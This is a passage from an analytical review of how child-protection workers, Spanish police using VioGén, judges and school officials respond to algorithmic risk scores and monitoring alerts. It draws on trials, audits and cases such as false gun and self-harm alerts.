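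Workers engaged most with scores that surprised them, and they usually found reasons to discount them. One team closed a report on a child with a score of 19 because the problems in the family's record were old and the agency had already investigated them. Others said that the score couldn't reflect a recent divorce, or that it counted allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

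Many of these explanations were sensible, because the tool did not use the new report. Others were based on misunderstandings, as when workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use them. Some workers admitted they had not read the training materials. Workers can dismiss any score, even a correct one, if they can always think of something it left out.

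Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases where a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the agency was already looking into an earlier report about the same child. The score was 20. A worker who felt uncomfortable messaged the colleagues handling the earlier report to propose a single investigation.

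Because the teams reached a view before opening the score, the transcripts come close to the before-and-after comparison that laboratory researchers use to measure reliance. But they don't show what happened to the children, so it is unclear whether the teams were right to stand by their decisions. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so they may respond differently now.

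In the transcripts, the Douglas County workers paid attention to information that the score left out, but mostly to defend a decision they had already made. This is also relevant to Grimon and Mills's account, because turning workers' attention to the new report may not help much once they have made up their minds.

The county's randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025, also found modest effects. As Eiermann and colleagues summarise it, workers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and treated low-risk cases much as before. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. Both changed decisions in the transcripts fit this explanation, since in each case a high score made somebody uneasy about closing a report.

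### Larger effects in Northampton County, fading effects elsewhere

The most recent trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found that a score changed more serious decisions. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. The supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received the score with the usual case records. When they had the score, the agency placed more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and provided more services for them. Little changed for children at lower risk.

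The score also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. This is encouraging, but later reports measure harm less directly than hospital visits do. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents someone might have reported, so placements could reduce reports even when the child would have been safe at home. Foster care is also a severe intervention for both the child and the parents. These scores usually predict removal, which the agency itself decides, so a rise in placements doesn't show that the predictions were right.

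In another large county, in the western United States, the score's effects were small and faded over time. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions made with and without access to the score, which a technical constraint made available only in morning meetings. The team's leader could choose to consult it on a dashboard. Workers with access investigated fewer low-risk families and more often sent low-risk cases to a less intrusive assessment. Their decisions about higher-risk families did not change.

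These effects shrank over time, even though recorded use of the dashboard seemed to rise. Workers may have learned to disregard the score, or they may have learned enough from it that they no longer needed it. The predictions may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. Haim and Vaithianathan's data cannot show which of these explanations are right.

This evidence is also weaker than a randomised trial. Timestamps from before the tool was introduced were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell morning meetings from afternoon ones or check whether the two had always differed. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, but the two groups also received somewhat different kinds of reports. Adjusting for such differences may not have accounted for all of them.

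Haim and Vaithianathan also tested the dashboard's colours, which ran from green to red, by comparing cases just above and just below each boundary. Most boundaries made no difference. But workers investigated cases just inside red ("very high") more often than those just below it in orange ("high"), and chose a formal investigation more often. This resembles the Douglas County workers' interest in extreme scores and suggests that a designer's choice of where red begins can affect which families get a visit.

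### Why the trials may differ

The timing of the score may explain part of the gap between the two Colorado trials. The counties had similar tools and both made decisions in teams. In Grimon and Mills's trial, workers saw the score after hearing the report but before deliberating, so it could influence which questions they asked. In Douglas County, workers were supposed to reach an initial view before seeing the score. That should make them less likely to defer to it blindly, but it also gives them a position to defend. A trial could test this by randomising when the team opens the score.

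In Northampton County, the score went to supervisors. A supervisor deciding which cases need closer scrutiny may be freer to act on it than a screening team, which must follow state rules on which allegations justify an investigation. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, a report could not lead to an investigation unless it alleged abuse or neglect as defined by law, however high the score. Screening teams there had more room to choose between borderline reports than to investigate every child with a high score.

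The trials also measured different things. Hospital records can show a benefit even when the total number of investigations stays the same. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how often workers investigated high-scoring children, they would have concluded that the score did almost nothing. The modest changes in Douglas County's screening decisions could therefore have come with a larger benefit to children, or with none.

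The trials also randomised differently. Grimon and Mills kept each family in the same group for the whole trial. The Douglas County trial assigned access by team and day, so workers might see a family's score after one report but not after the next. That design can show the effect of the score on a single decision, but it makes any effect that builds up over several reports harder to measure.

Chance could also account for much of the difference. The range around the 29% estimate is wide enough to include a small benefit, which might not be very different from the result in Douglas County. There have been too few trials so far to credit any one feature, such as the timing of the score, with the better results.

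### Racial disparities

Critics worry that these tools will make existing racial disparities worse. In the United States, Black children are nearly twice as likely as white children to face an investigation. If agencies have investigated Black families too readily, those families will have longer records and therefore higher scores.

Automatically following the score would probably have widened the gap in Allegheny County. Fogliato and colleagues compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced with what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of families, chosen by highest score.

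| Share of referrals investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points both before and after the tool was introduced. It would have been 15 points under the score alone, and was smaller because workers also used other information, such as the allegation itself. The gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods shrank from 5 points to 1, but would have been 11 under the score alone. Workers did not seem to respond to the score differently depending on the child's race, whereas some studies have found that judges' overrides widened racial gaps.

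A study with more years of data found that the tool did narrow the racial gap. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home by nearly half, or about 1.7 points.

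These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fogliato and colleagues had three years of data, so they could easily have missed a 3-point change. They also compared Black children with all others, including those of unknown race, rather than with white children only. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so she had an interest in the result, although she also co-wrote the study that found small, fading effects in the western county.

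Grimon and Mills found a much larger effect, though in a much smaller group of children. When workers did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When they saw it, the gap almost disappeared. A low score may have reassured workers who would otherwise have investigated as a precaution. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the 60-point figure is very uncertain. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton County.

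Some evidence from outside these trials is less favourable, especially on poverty. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research by Parker and colleagues (2022) in which a predictive tool led to more investigations of poorer families in some counties and smaller disparities in others. They also cite Eiermann's (2024) study of 121 counties, in which such tools seemed to narrow racial gaps but may have increased interventions in low-income families. Both studies covered tools that agencies use after an investigation has begun, so the results may not apply to the first decision about a report.

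In Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, the racial gap narrowed mostly among high-risk referrals, where the county's default was to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. A default leaves workers less room to treat similar families differently, and decisions did become more consistent across workers. But the same default may have led workers to defer to the 41 wrong mandatory flags. A county that uses this kind of default to reduce disparities therefore needs supervisors who will readily approve overrides when flags are wrong.

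## Risk scores shown to police officers and judges

In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with a mandatory flag. Police officers in Spain follow a stricter rule when they assess reports of domestic violence. They may raise the risk level the computer gives a woman but may not lower it, and they seldom change it. American judges are much freer to disregard risk scores. In the first randomised trial in a court, showing judges a score made little difference to their decisions.

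### How VioGén sets a woman's protection

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by her current or former male partner. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and it covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets out the current rules.

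Officers first interview the woman and try to check her account with witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself. An officer then fills in a questionnaire. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes 35 questions, including ones about the intensity of the abuse, the man's access to weapons and whether the woman is thinking of leaving him. The software gives each answer a fixed weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a risk level. It does this for every report, whether or not the officer is in doubt.

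Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains how the developers set the thresholds for an earlier version of the form. Totals could run from 0 to about 77. A total above 21.9 meant medium risk, above 34.7 high, and above 45.3 extreme. The developers wanted to place few dangerous cases at the lowest level, but also to match the number of women at each level to the resources available to protect them. So a woman may be placed at a low level partly because the police have more urgent cases.

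Each level sets protective measures that the police must carry out and a deadline for the next assessment. A woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock. The case counts below come from the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

| Risk level | Next assessment due within | Active cases, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
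| Low | 60 days, or 90 if no court order is in force | 89,006 (85%) |
| Medium | 30 days | 14,753 (14%) |
| High | 7 days | 988 (0.9%) |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 23 (0.02%) |

### How often officers keep the computed level

Officers keep the computed level in about 95% of assessments. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. A decade later, officials gave the New York Times the same figure for an investigation that The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The study is older than the current questionnaire, so today's rate could be different. Eticas also writes that 95% of officers did not change the score, which is a different claim, because a few officers could have made most of the overrides.

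A rate this high may overstate how much officers defer to the tool. The level summarises answers that the officer has just given after investigating the case, so it should often match the officer's own judgment. Officers who think the level is too high have to keep it. Under the current rules, officers can also redo the form until the report goes to court, for up to 72 hours. An officer who thinks the level is too low could therefore change a doubtful answer instead of overriding the result, and a count of overrides would miss this.

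None of this shows that officers think carefully about the risk level once they see it. In *AI that suggests solutions*, Sanz Gallardo (2026) argues that the level anchors their judgement and reduces human oversight, which European law requires for high-risk AI systems, to a formality. This is plausible for later assessments, when officers already know the previous level, but less convincing for the first interview, which takes place before any level exists. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers about how officers use the tool.

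### When a low score ends scrutiny

At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after police assessed their risk with VioGén, according to The Star. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the system had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, had been rated low risk. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again.

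The 55 killings are weaker evidence against the score than they seem, because most women are rated at the bottom levels. Eticas' figures show that negligible and low cases made up about 87% of active cases in 2021, and more in earlier years. If the score had no predictive value, about 85 of the 98 killings would have been at those levels. On these numbers, a woman rated medium or higher was roughly five times as likely to be killed as one rated lower, even though she received more protection. This comparison is rough, because the killings happened over many years and the 87% is for 2021 alone.

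Killings are also very rare among the women VioGén covers, at about one in 3,400 over 17 years. Raising every low-risk case to medium would multiply the medium-risk caseload by seven, and nearly all the extra visits would go to women who would not have been killed.

The greater danger is that errors are harder to find when the risk level is low. If the system wrongly rates a woman as high-risk, an officer will reassess her within a week and the level can come down. If it wrongly rates her as low-risk, the police may not reassess her for two or three months unless she makes a new complaint or they receive other new information. The rule that officers can only raise a level is meant to protect women, but it has no effect until an officer looks at the case.

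A low rating can also affect both the court's decision and later police monitoring. Judges see the rating when they decide whether to grant a restraining order. If it contributes to a refusal, the woman has a low rating and no court order, which are the main conditions for the police to stop monitoring her case. Before stopping, they must contact her at least once, reassess the risk after the court's decision, and conclude that the conditions for another attack are absent. Since 2019, VioGén has also attached a note to some reports warning the judge of a possible homicide and recommending an expert evaluation, but only in cases rated medium or higher.

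Even a medium rating can leave a dangerously long gap between police follow-ups. In January 2025, a woman named Lina told police in Benalmádena, Spain, that her ex-partner had been threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium, and a court refused her request for a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her ex-partner. The next police follow-up was due within 30 days. A high rating would have shortened that to a week, although nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

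The BBC could not interview the judge who refused the order, so it is unclear how much the rating influenced the decision. Another judge in the same court, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, said VioGén was "far from the only" thing she considers. She sometimes grants orders to women whose risk is rated negligible or low, and sometimes finds no danger to women whose risk is rated medium or high.

### The ministry's reply and the 2025 revision

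Eticas offered in 2018 to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then audited the system from outside, using interviews with women who had been through it and public court data on women who had been killed. Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, dismissed the result, asking the BBC, "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?"

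He has a point, because records of women who were killed can't show how often the system was right about everyone else. But the ministry controls the data and has rarely shared it with academics. Eticas notes that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped to develop it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that one of these, a 2017 study by López-Ossorio's team, found an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.80. Medina, one of the more sceptical outsiders, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was "among the best things available".

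López-Ossorio also told the BBC that reporting a man and coming under police protection substantially lowers a woman's risk of further violence. That may well be true, and it supports protecting women, but it doesn't show that the score gives the most protection to the women who need it most. The ministry's guide for officers, *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), more modestly describes a risk assessment as an aid to professional decisions, not a prediction of the future.

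The ministry's revised rules for the system took effect on 30 June 2025. They abolish the negligible level, partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. Sanz Gallardo presents the reform as giving officers more room for judgement, but their power to override is much the same as before, since they can still only raise the level.

The revision may also have changed how cases are labeled more than how police handle them. In 2021, 87% of active cases were in the two lowest risk levels. In October 2025, 85% were in the single level that replaced them. Eticas reported in 2022 that police had to reassess low-risk cases every 60 days. The new rules allow 90 days if no court order is in force, so some women may now wait longer for a reassessment.

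In March 2026, the Madrid regional government asked the central government to review the questionnaires. Comunidad de Madrid (2026) reported that three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk. Four deaths are too few to judge the new system, particularly since about 89% of Madrid's active cases were rated low risk.

### Risk scores in American courts

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. One of the best-known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors to score risks such as missing a court date or committing a new offence. Researchers randomised whether judges received the PSA in a field trial of 1,891 cases, which *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) calls the first of its kind.

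In the trial, judges who received the PSA followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. But their decisions were no better than decisions made without it at separating defendants who reoffended from those who didn't, and this held across race and gender. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, report that the trial found little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The judges would probably have made most of the same decisions without the PSA, though the trial could have missed a small effect.

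The judges may have been right not to rely on the PSA. Compared with decisions that judges made alone, its recommendations had more false positives and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily. A better algorithm might deserve more of judges' attention. In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A simulation suggested that the researchers' algorithm could reduce crime by up to a quarter, or jailing by up to 42%. Both figures are best-case estimates that assume judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations.

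Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores changed judges' decisions, leading to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter sentences for people with lower ones. But judges used the scores less over time, and the tool did not produce the public safety gains its designers had expected.

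Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this decline should ease fears that judges will come to rely on scores too much. It is some evidence against automation bias, but it comes from one state, and the cause of the decline is as unclear as the cause of the fading effect in the western child-protection county.

Other studies report slightly more favourable results but are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies in which courts' use of risk assessments was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

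### Who benefits when judges override

Judges in Virginia departed from the score differently for different defendants. They were often lenient with young defendants, even those with high scores. Employment and marital status also predicted more lenient departures. Black defendants received longer sentences than the score alone would have implied.

A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old may know that he is more likely to reoffend but think he deserves less punishment. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, always following the score would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. The racial difference is much harder to defend in this way. It could reflect bias, or partly reflect details of the cases that the researchers' data did not include.

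A bail reform in Kentucky recommended a default decision based on the defendant's risk score. According to Lee and colleagues, a study by Albright found that judges overrode the default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, however, reduced racial disparities when they departed from the score, so human discretion doesn't reliably narrow or widen them.

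Some judges also override the algorithm much better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. All of the judges had extra information, but only some picked out the relevant parts. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

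### Why officers and judges may respond differently

The contrast is partly due to differences in what researchers have measured. In Spain, they have counted how often officers agree with the score, but nobody has compared officers who see it with officers who don't. The American trial compared decisions made with and without the score, and found that the score had almost no effect despite 70% agreement. VioGén's risk level could therefore influence officers' opinions less than the 95% agreement rate suggests. The level still has a large influence on protection, because the rules attach mandatory measures to it.

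Judges may resist algorithms because they are used to having the last word, but reviewers without that authority also hold to their own views. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork that found strong resistance to algorithms in a large American police department as well as in a criminal court. In their own experiment, admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score for each of 19,545 applications, supplied by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The models disagreed about more than 70% of applicants, yet a more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission.

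The same experiment makes it harder to blame workload alone, because the admissions officers were handling more applications than usual. Eticas does cite an observation that Spanish officers relied on VioGén more when the pandemic added to their work, but gives no figures. Workload may matter more because an officer who accepts a low risk level avoids the immediate extra work of overriding it. Raising the level commits the police to more visits or even a permanent guard, and the officer must alert superiors if the unit can't provide them.

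Fear of blame doesn't explain the pattern well, because an officer worried about being blamed for a killing would have good reason to raise the level often. Few people would complain about too much protection. Officers may instead feel that the computed level protects them, because they can say they followed the protocol. This is a guess, since none of these studies measured liability.

The rules on overriding probably matter more. The Spanish rules on raising a level say that the officer should act on signs that the questionnaire does not cover, so an officer who has the same facts as the software but finds them more alarming has no clear grounds for an override. The rules don't mention a supervisor's approval, so the need for permission is unlikely to be what holds officers back. Judges have fewer limits of this kind, and they receive a score that someone else has calculated, along with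 the charges and the lawyers' arguments. In Kentucky, judges still departed from a default based on the score.

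## Alerts about what students write on school accounts

School officials who receive an alert about a student's writing often have less information than police in Spain, who have usually interviewed a woman before software rates her risk. Sometimes the officials have only a screenshot, sent to their phone late at night. Monitoring software responds to something a student has just typed or saved, unlike the dropout predictions that schools also receive.

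Thousands of American school districts use such software. Gaggle, one of the largest providers, covers 5.8 million students in more than 1,500 districts, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026). It works through the Google or Microsoft accounts that schools give students, so it also covers what they write at home, even on their own computers, while logged in.

### From a document to a phone call

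Gaggle's software scans emails, documents, chats and images for signs of self-harm, violence, drug use or bullying. The company's reviewers check what it flags and decide what to pass on. They email the school about "questionable content", such as a mention of suicide with no sign of immediate danger. If the danger seems imminent, they phone. According to a Gaggle handout, schools must return the call to confirm that someone is dealing with it. Cai notes that reports can go to the police if no administrator is available.

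Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | 2024–25 school year |
|---|---|
| Items the software scanned | 6.9 billion |
| Items that reviewers read | 8.7 million |
| Alerts about questionable content | 455,348 |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 |

On these figures, reviewers passed on about 5.5% of what they read. In *Unlocking Student Safety*, McIntosh-Goldman (2025) wrote on Gaggle's blog that reviewers had sent alerts for less than 3% of the content the AI flagged that year. The two figures may measure different things. Both come from Gaggle, which sells human review as its advantage over cheaper AI-only rivals, and outsiders can't check either.

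Human review may also be quick. Critics cited by Cai say Gaggle expects low-paid contract reviewers to handle hundreds of incidents an hour, which would leave less than 20 seconds for each. Many competitors don't seem to have human reviewers. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that ten advertised automated flagging but only six advertised a human review team. Two offered to have their own staff respond to crises, and those staff could contact the police at their discretion.

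### What one district received

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, switched on Gaggle in November 2023. In the first few weeks it received 188 alerts, nine of them urgent, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district with alerts*. Many staff had expected alerts to be rare. The district had put mental health workers on the contact lists without training them, and a school board member said some had no idea what the notifications were or what to do with them. The superintendent apologised to staff for alerts that arrived outside working hours.

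Even then, Gaggle was far more selective than the district's old keyword filter, which produced 546,572 detections over the same weeks. But staff still had to respond to each alert, and Kansas law requires a parent's consent before a school evaluates a student's mental health. A mental health worker who received an alert about suicidal thoughts could therefore do little until someone had reached the parents.

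The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation that obtained a school district's records. The monitoring software, Gaggle, alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

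A precision of just over a third is higher than that of most sepsis alerts described earlier. But this measure is generous, because officials could count anything they thought worth following up as an "issue", and only a small share of the early alerts were urgent. Officials may also have wrongly dismissed some alerts, since a student asked about a worrying message can say it was a joke.

The high rate of dismissals suggests that officials in Lawrence did not simply defer to the alerts. But they sometimes confronted the student before dismissing an alert. The principal's office called in students from a photography class because the software had flagged their pictures for nudity. The software had also deleted the photos from their school accounts, so only students with their own backups could show that the alert was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

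Alerts could also involve old work. In The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved*, a student recalls that on her last day of school, an administrator handed her a flagged paper she had written four years earlier. The alert came much too late for early intervention, whatever the paper contained.

### Why a filtered stream can still be mostly wrong

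Reviewers can discard 97% of the items the software flags and still send schools mostly false alerts. Suppose the software flags 10,000 items, of which 100 come from students in real trouble, and reviewers pass on 300. Even if those 300 include all 100 true cases, two-thirds of the alerts are false. The share of items discarded measures how much work reviewers save the school, but not how often the remaining alerts are right.

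True cases can easily be this rare. Ormerod, Patel and Wang (2023), in *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses*, describe a system that the testing company Cambium Assessment uses to find threats, reports of abuse and signs of suicide risk in students' test answers. They estimate that about 0.012% of answers, or 120 in a million, are truly alarming. When the system sends the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers to human reviewers, it catches 97.6% of the alarming ones. Reviewers therefore read 1,000 of every million answers to find about 117 alarming ones, a precision of roughly 12%.

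If the system sent reviewers 4% of answers instead, it would catch 99.9% of the alarming ones, but reviewers would have to read 40,000 answers per million to find about three more. Ormerod and colleagues accept a very large number of false positives because missing a student in danger is much worse.

Company reviewers probably reason similarly when deciding what to pass on. They don't know the student, and they may not know that a violent story was an English assignment. If they discard a real suicide note, the company could face a scandal, while a false alert mostly burdens the school and the student.

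Nobody outside Gaggle can tell how many true cases its software or reviewers miss. After 30 days, the company deletes content that doesn't indicate a threat, according to its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*. If a student attempts suicide two months after a reviewer dismissed a message, the message may no longer exist.

### When officials act on an alert

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school was chatting with classmates through her school account. They had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, she was interrogated, strip-searched and held overnight in a jail cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and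 a psychological evaluation.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school had not used the system as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The school may not have felt free to do so, because Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. An official who thought the girl was joking might still have reported her.

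*Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a more recent case in Arizona, in which a student was at home drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother, and deleted it without sending it. Within an hour the principal phoned his mother to report a threat. She explained that it was a joke, and the student had no disciplinary record, but the school suspended him anyway. The family's lawsuit is before a state court.

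In both cases the software correctly detected the words, but there was apparently no danger. A school that punishes students for the words themselves has little reason to investigate whether there is a danger, because the screenshot already proves the offence. The principal in Arizona heard the mother's explanation, so this wasn't a simple case of deference to the software, but the explanation didn't change the decision.

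An arrest can also make an alert look more accurate than it was. Signegy's *The Beaumont Lockdown*, a software vendor's blog post, describes a Gaggle alert in March 2026 that led to an hour-long lockdown at a middle school in Beaumont, Texas. Police charged a student with making a terroristic threat but found no weapon. The post presents the alert as having detected a real threat and prevented an incident, but it gives no evidence that the student planned an attack.

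Alerts about self-harm can lead to forced psychiatric examinations. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, officers told the school board that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that allows authorities to have people examined against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others. The nearly 500 alerts probably include only the more serious ones, since Lawrence, a much smaller district, received more than twice as many in ten months.

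Officials decided on these 72 examinations after seeing the alerts, and the figures don't include what the doctors found, so they don't show whether the alerts were right. The programme may have done a great deal of good if most of the students were in acute danger, but if doctors sent most of them home the same day, many children went through a frightening experience for little benefit. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that a really high number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

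Even a correct alert can harm a student by revealing something else. Newsday reports that when Durham Public Schools in North Carolina tried Gaggle, a self-harm alert led to a student being outed to their family, according to an LGBTQ+ advocate. Another student raised concerns about losing trust in teachers. The school board decided the technology wasn't worth the damage to students' relationships with adults and stopped using it.

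### Claims of lives saved

Many officials believe the alerts save lives. The superintendent in Lawrence said so within weeks of the launch, and officials there have since said the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle claims it helped save 1,088 students' lives in the 2024–25 school year, or about one for every 25 emergency calls.

These accounts deserve some weight, because the officials spoke to the students and saw how distressed they were. But most people who write about suicide don't die by it, so an official who helps a student after an alert can't know what would have happened otherwise. Staff, parents or friends may already have known the student was struggling.

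The evidence Gaggle offers is mostly of this kind. Budington asked the Lawrence district for any audits of the software's accuracy or bias, and the district replied that it had none (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). Gaggle sent two anecdotes and a survey of educators. In the survey, educators who used student safety platforms reported that the platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 enrolled students over two years. At that rate, Gaggle would help prevent about 14,500 suicides a year among its 5.8 million students, more than 13 times the company's own count of lives saved. People who use these systems evidently can't reliably estimate how many suicides the systems prevent.

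*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 counties that had made sustained use of Beacon, a competitor's alert system, with 1,236 that had not. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but from 2021 to 2022 the rates were 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon, after adjustment for demographics and region.

This is better evidence than a list of rescues, but it can't firmly establish cause, a limitation noted in the study. Schools chose whether to buy the system and keep it, and those that did may also have hired more counsellors or recovered from the pandemic more easily. A county's suicide rate also includes young people whom the software doesn't monitor, so it would be surprising if the software cut the whole county's rate by a quarter.

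Results from a single district can be even more misleading. According to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian's system and has had none in the four years since. If the underlying rate had been two a year and the deaths were independent, the chance of four years without any would be only about one in 3,000. But a district is most likely to buy such a system after an unusually bad period, so its long-run average may be lower. If that average was one suicide every two years, four years without any would happen by luck about one time in seven. Companies with hundreds of customers can also choose to publicize the district with the best results.

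To test these claims, districts would need to record what staff knew before each alert, how they responded to it, and whether the student later needed hospital treatment for self-harm. The research organisation RAND has similarly advised districts to track what happens to students after a suicide-risk alert, according to K-12 Dive.

No independent study has yet shown that monitoring reduces suicide or violence. Tracking would not be enough without a comparison group. Withholding an urgent alert would be hard to justify, but districts about to adopt a system could join a stepped-wedge trial, like the one designed to test a suicide-risk model in three health systems. Hospital visits for self-harm are more common than deaths, so measuring them could give a useful answer sooner.

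### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Some schools also use software that looks for guns on security cameras, with a similar chain of reviewers. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a system called Omnilert raised an alert about Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a crisp packet. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

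| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

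Police drew their guns on Allen. Trained reviewers had looked at the image and correctly overridden the flag within two minutes. The system sent out the cancellation, but the principal didn't notice it. According to the Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but learned of the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

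Under the district's rules, only the central safety staff were supposed to decide whether to call the police, and principals received alerts "for awareness purposes". But a principal who sees a possible gun at school is unlikely to treat the alert as background information. Even after examining the image, the principal in this case either mistook a crisp packet for a possible weapon or didn't feel safe ruling one out.

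Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them from the police department. One of the three people who cancelled the alert also worked with the police. So the department already had enough information to recognize the false alarm when the precinct sent officers. By then the alert had passed from the principal to the school's officer to the precinct, and the officers on the street received a report of a person with a weapon.

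The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Waiting for the safety staff to confirm the alert before sending it to everyone else would have taken about two minutes and probably prevented the incident.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and testing for this would require comparing false alerts across students. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and the inspector general's reasoning doesn't address that.

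### When each stage relies on another

Two reviews protect a student much better than one only if both reviewers examine the flag themselves. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of false flags. If they judge independently, 4% of false flags get through. If the second reviewer assumes the first has checked and follows the flag, 20% get through. If the first reviewer also becomes less careful, knowing someone else will look later, two reviews can be worse than one careful one.

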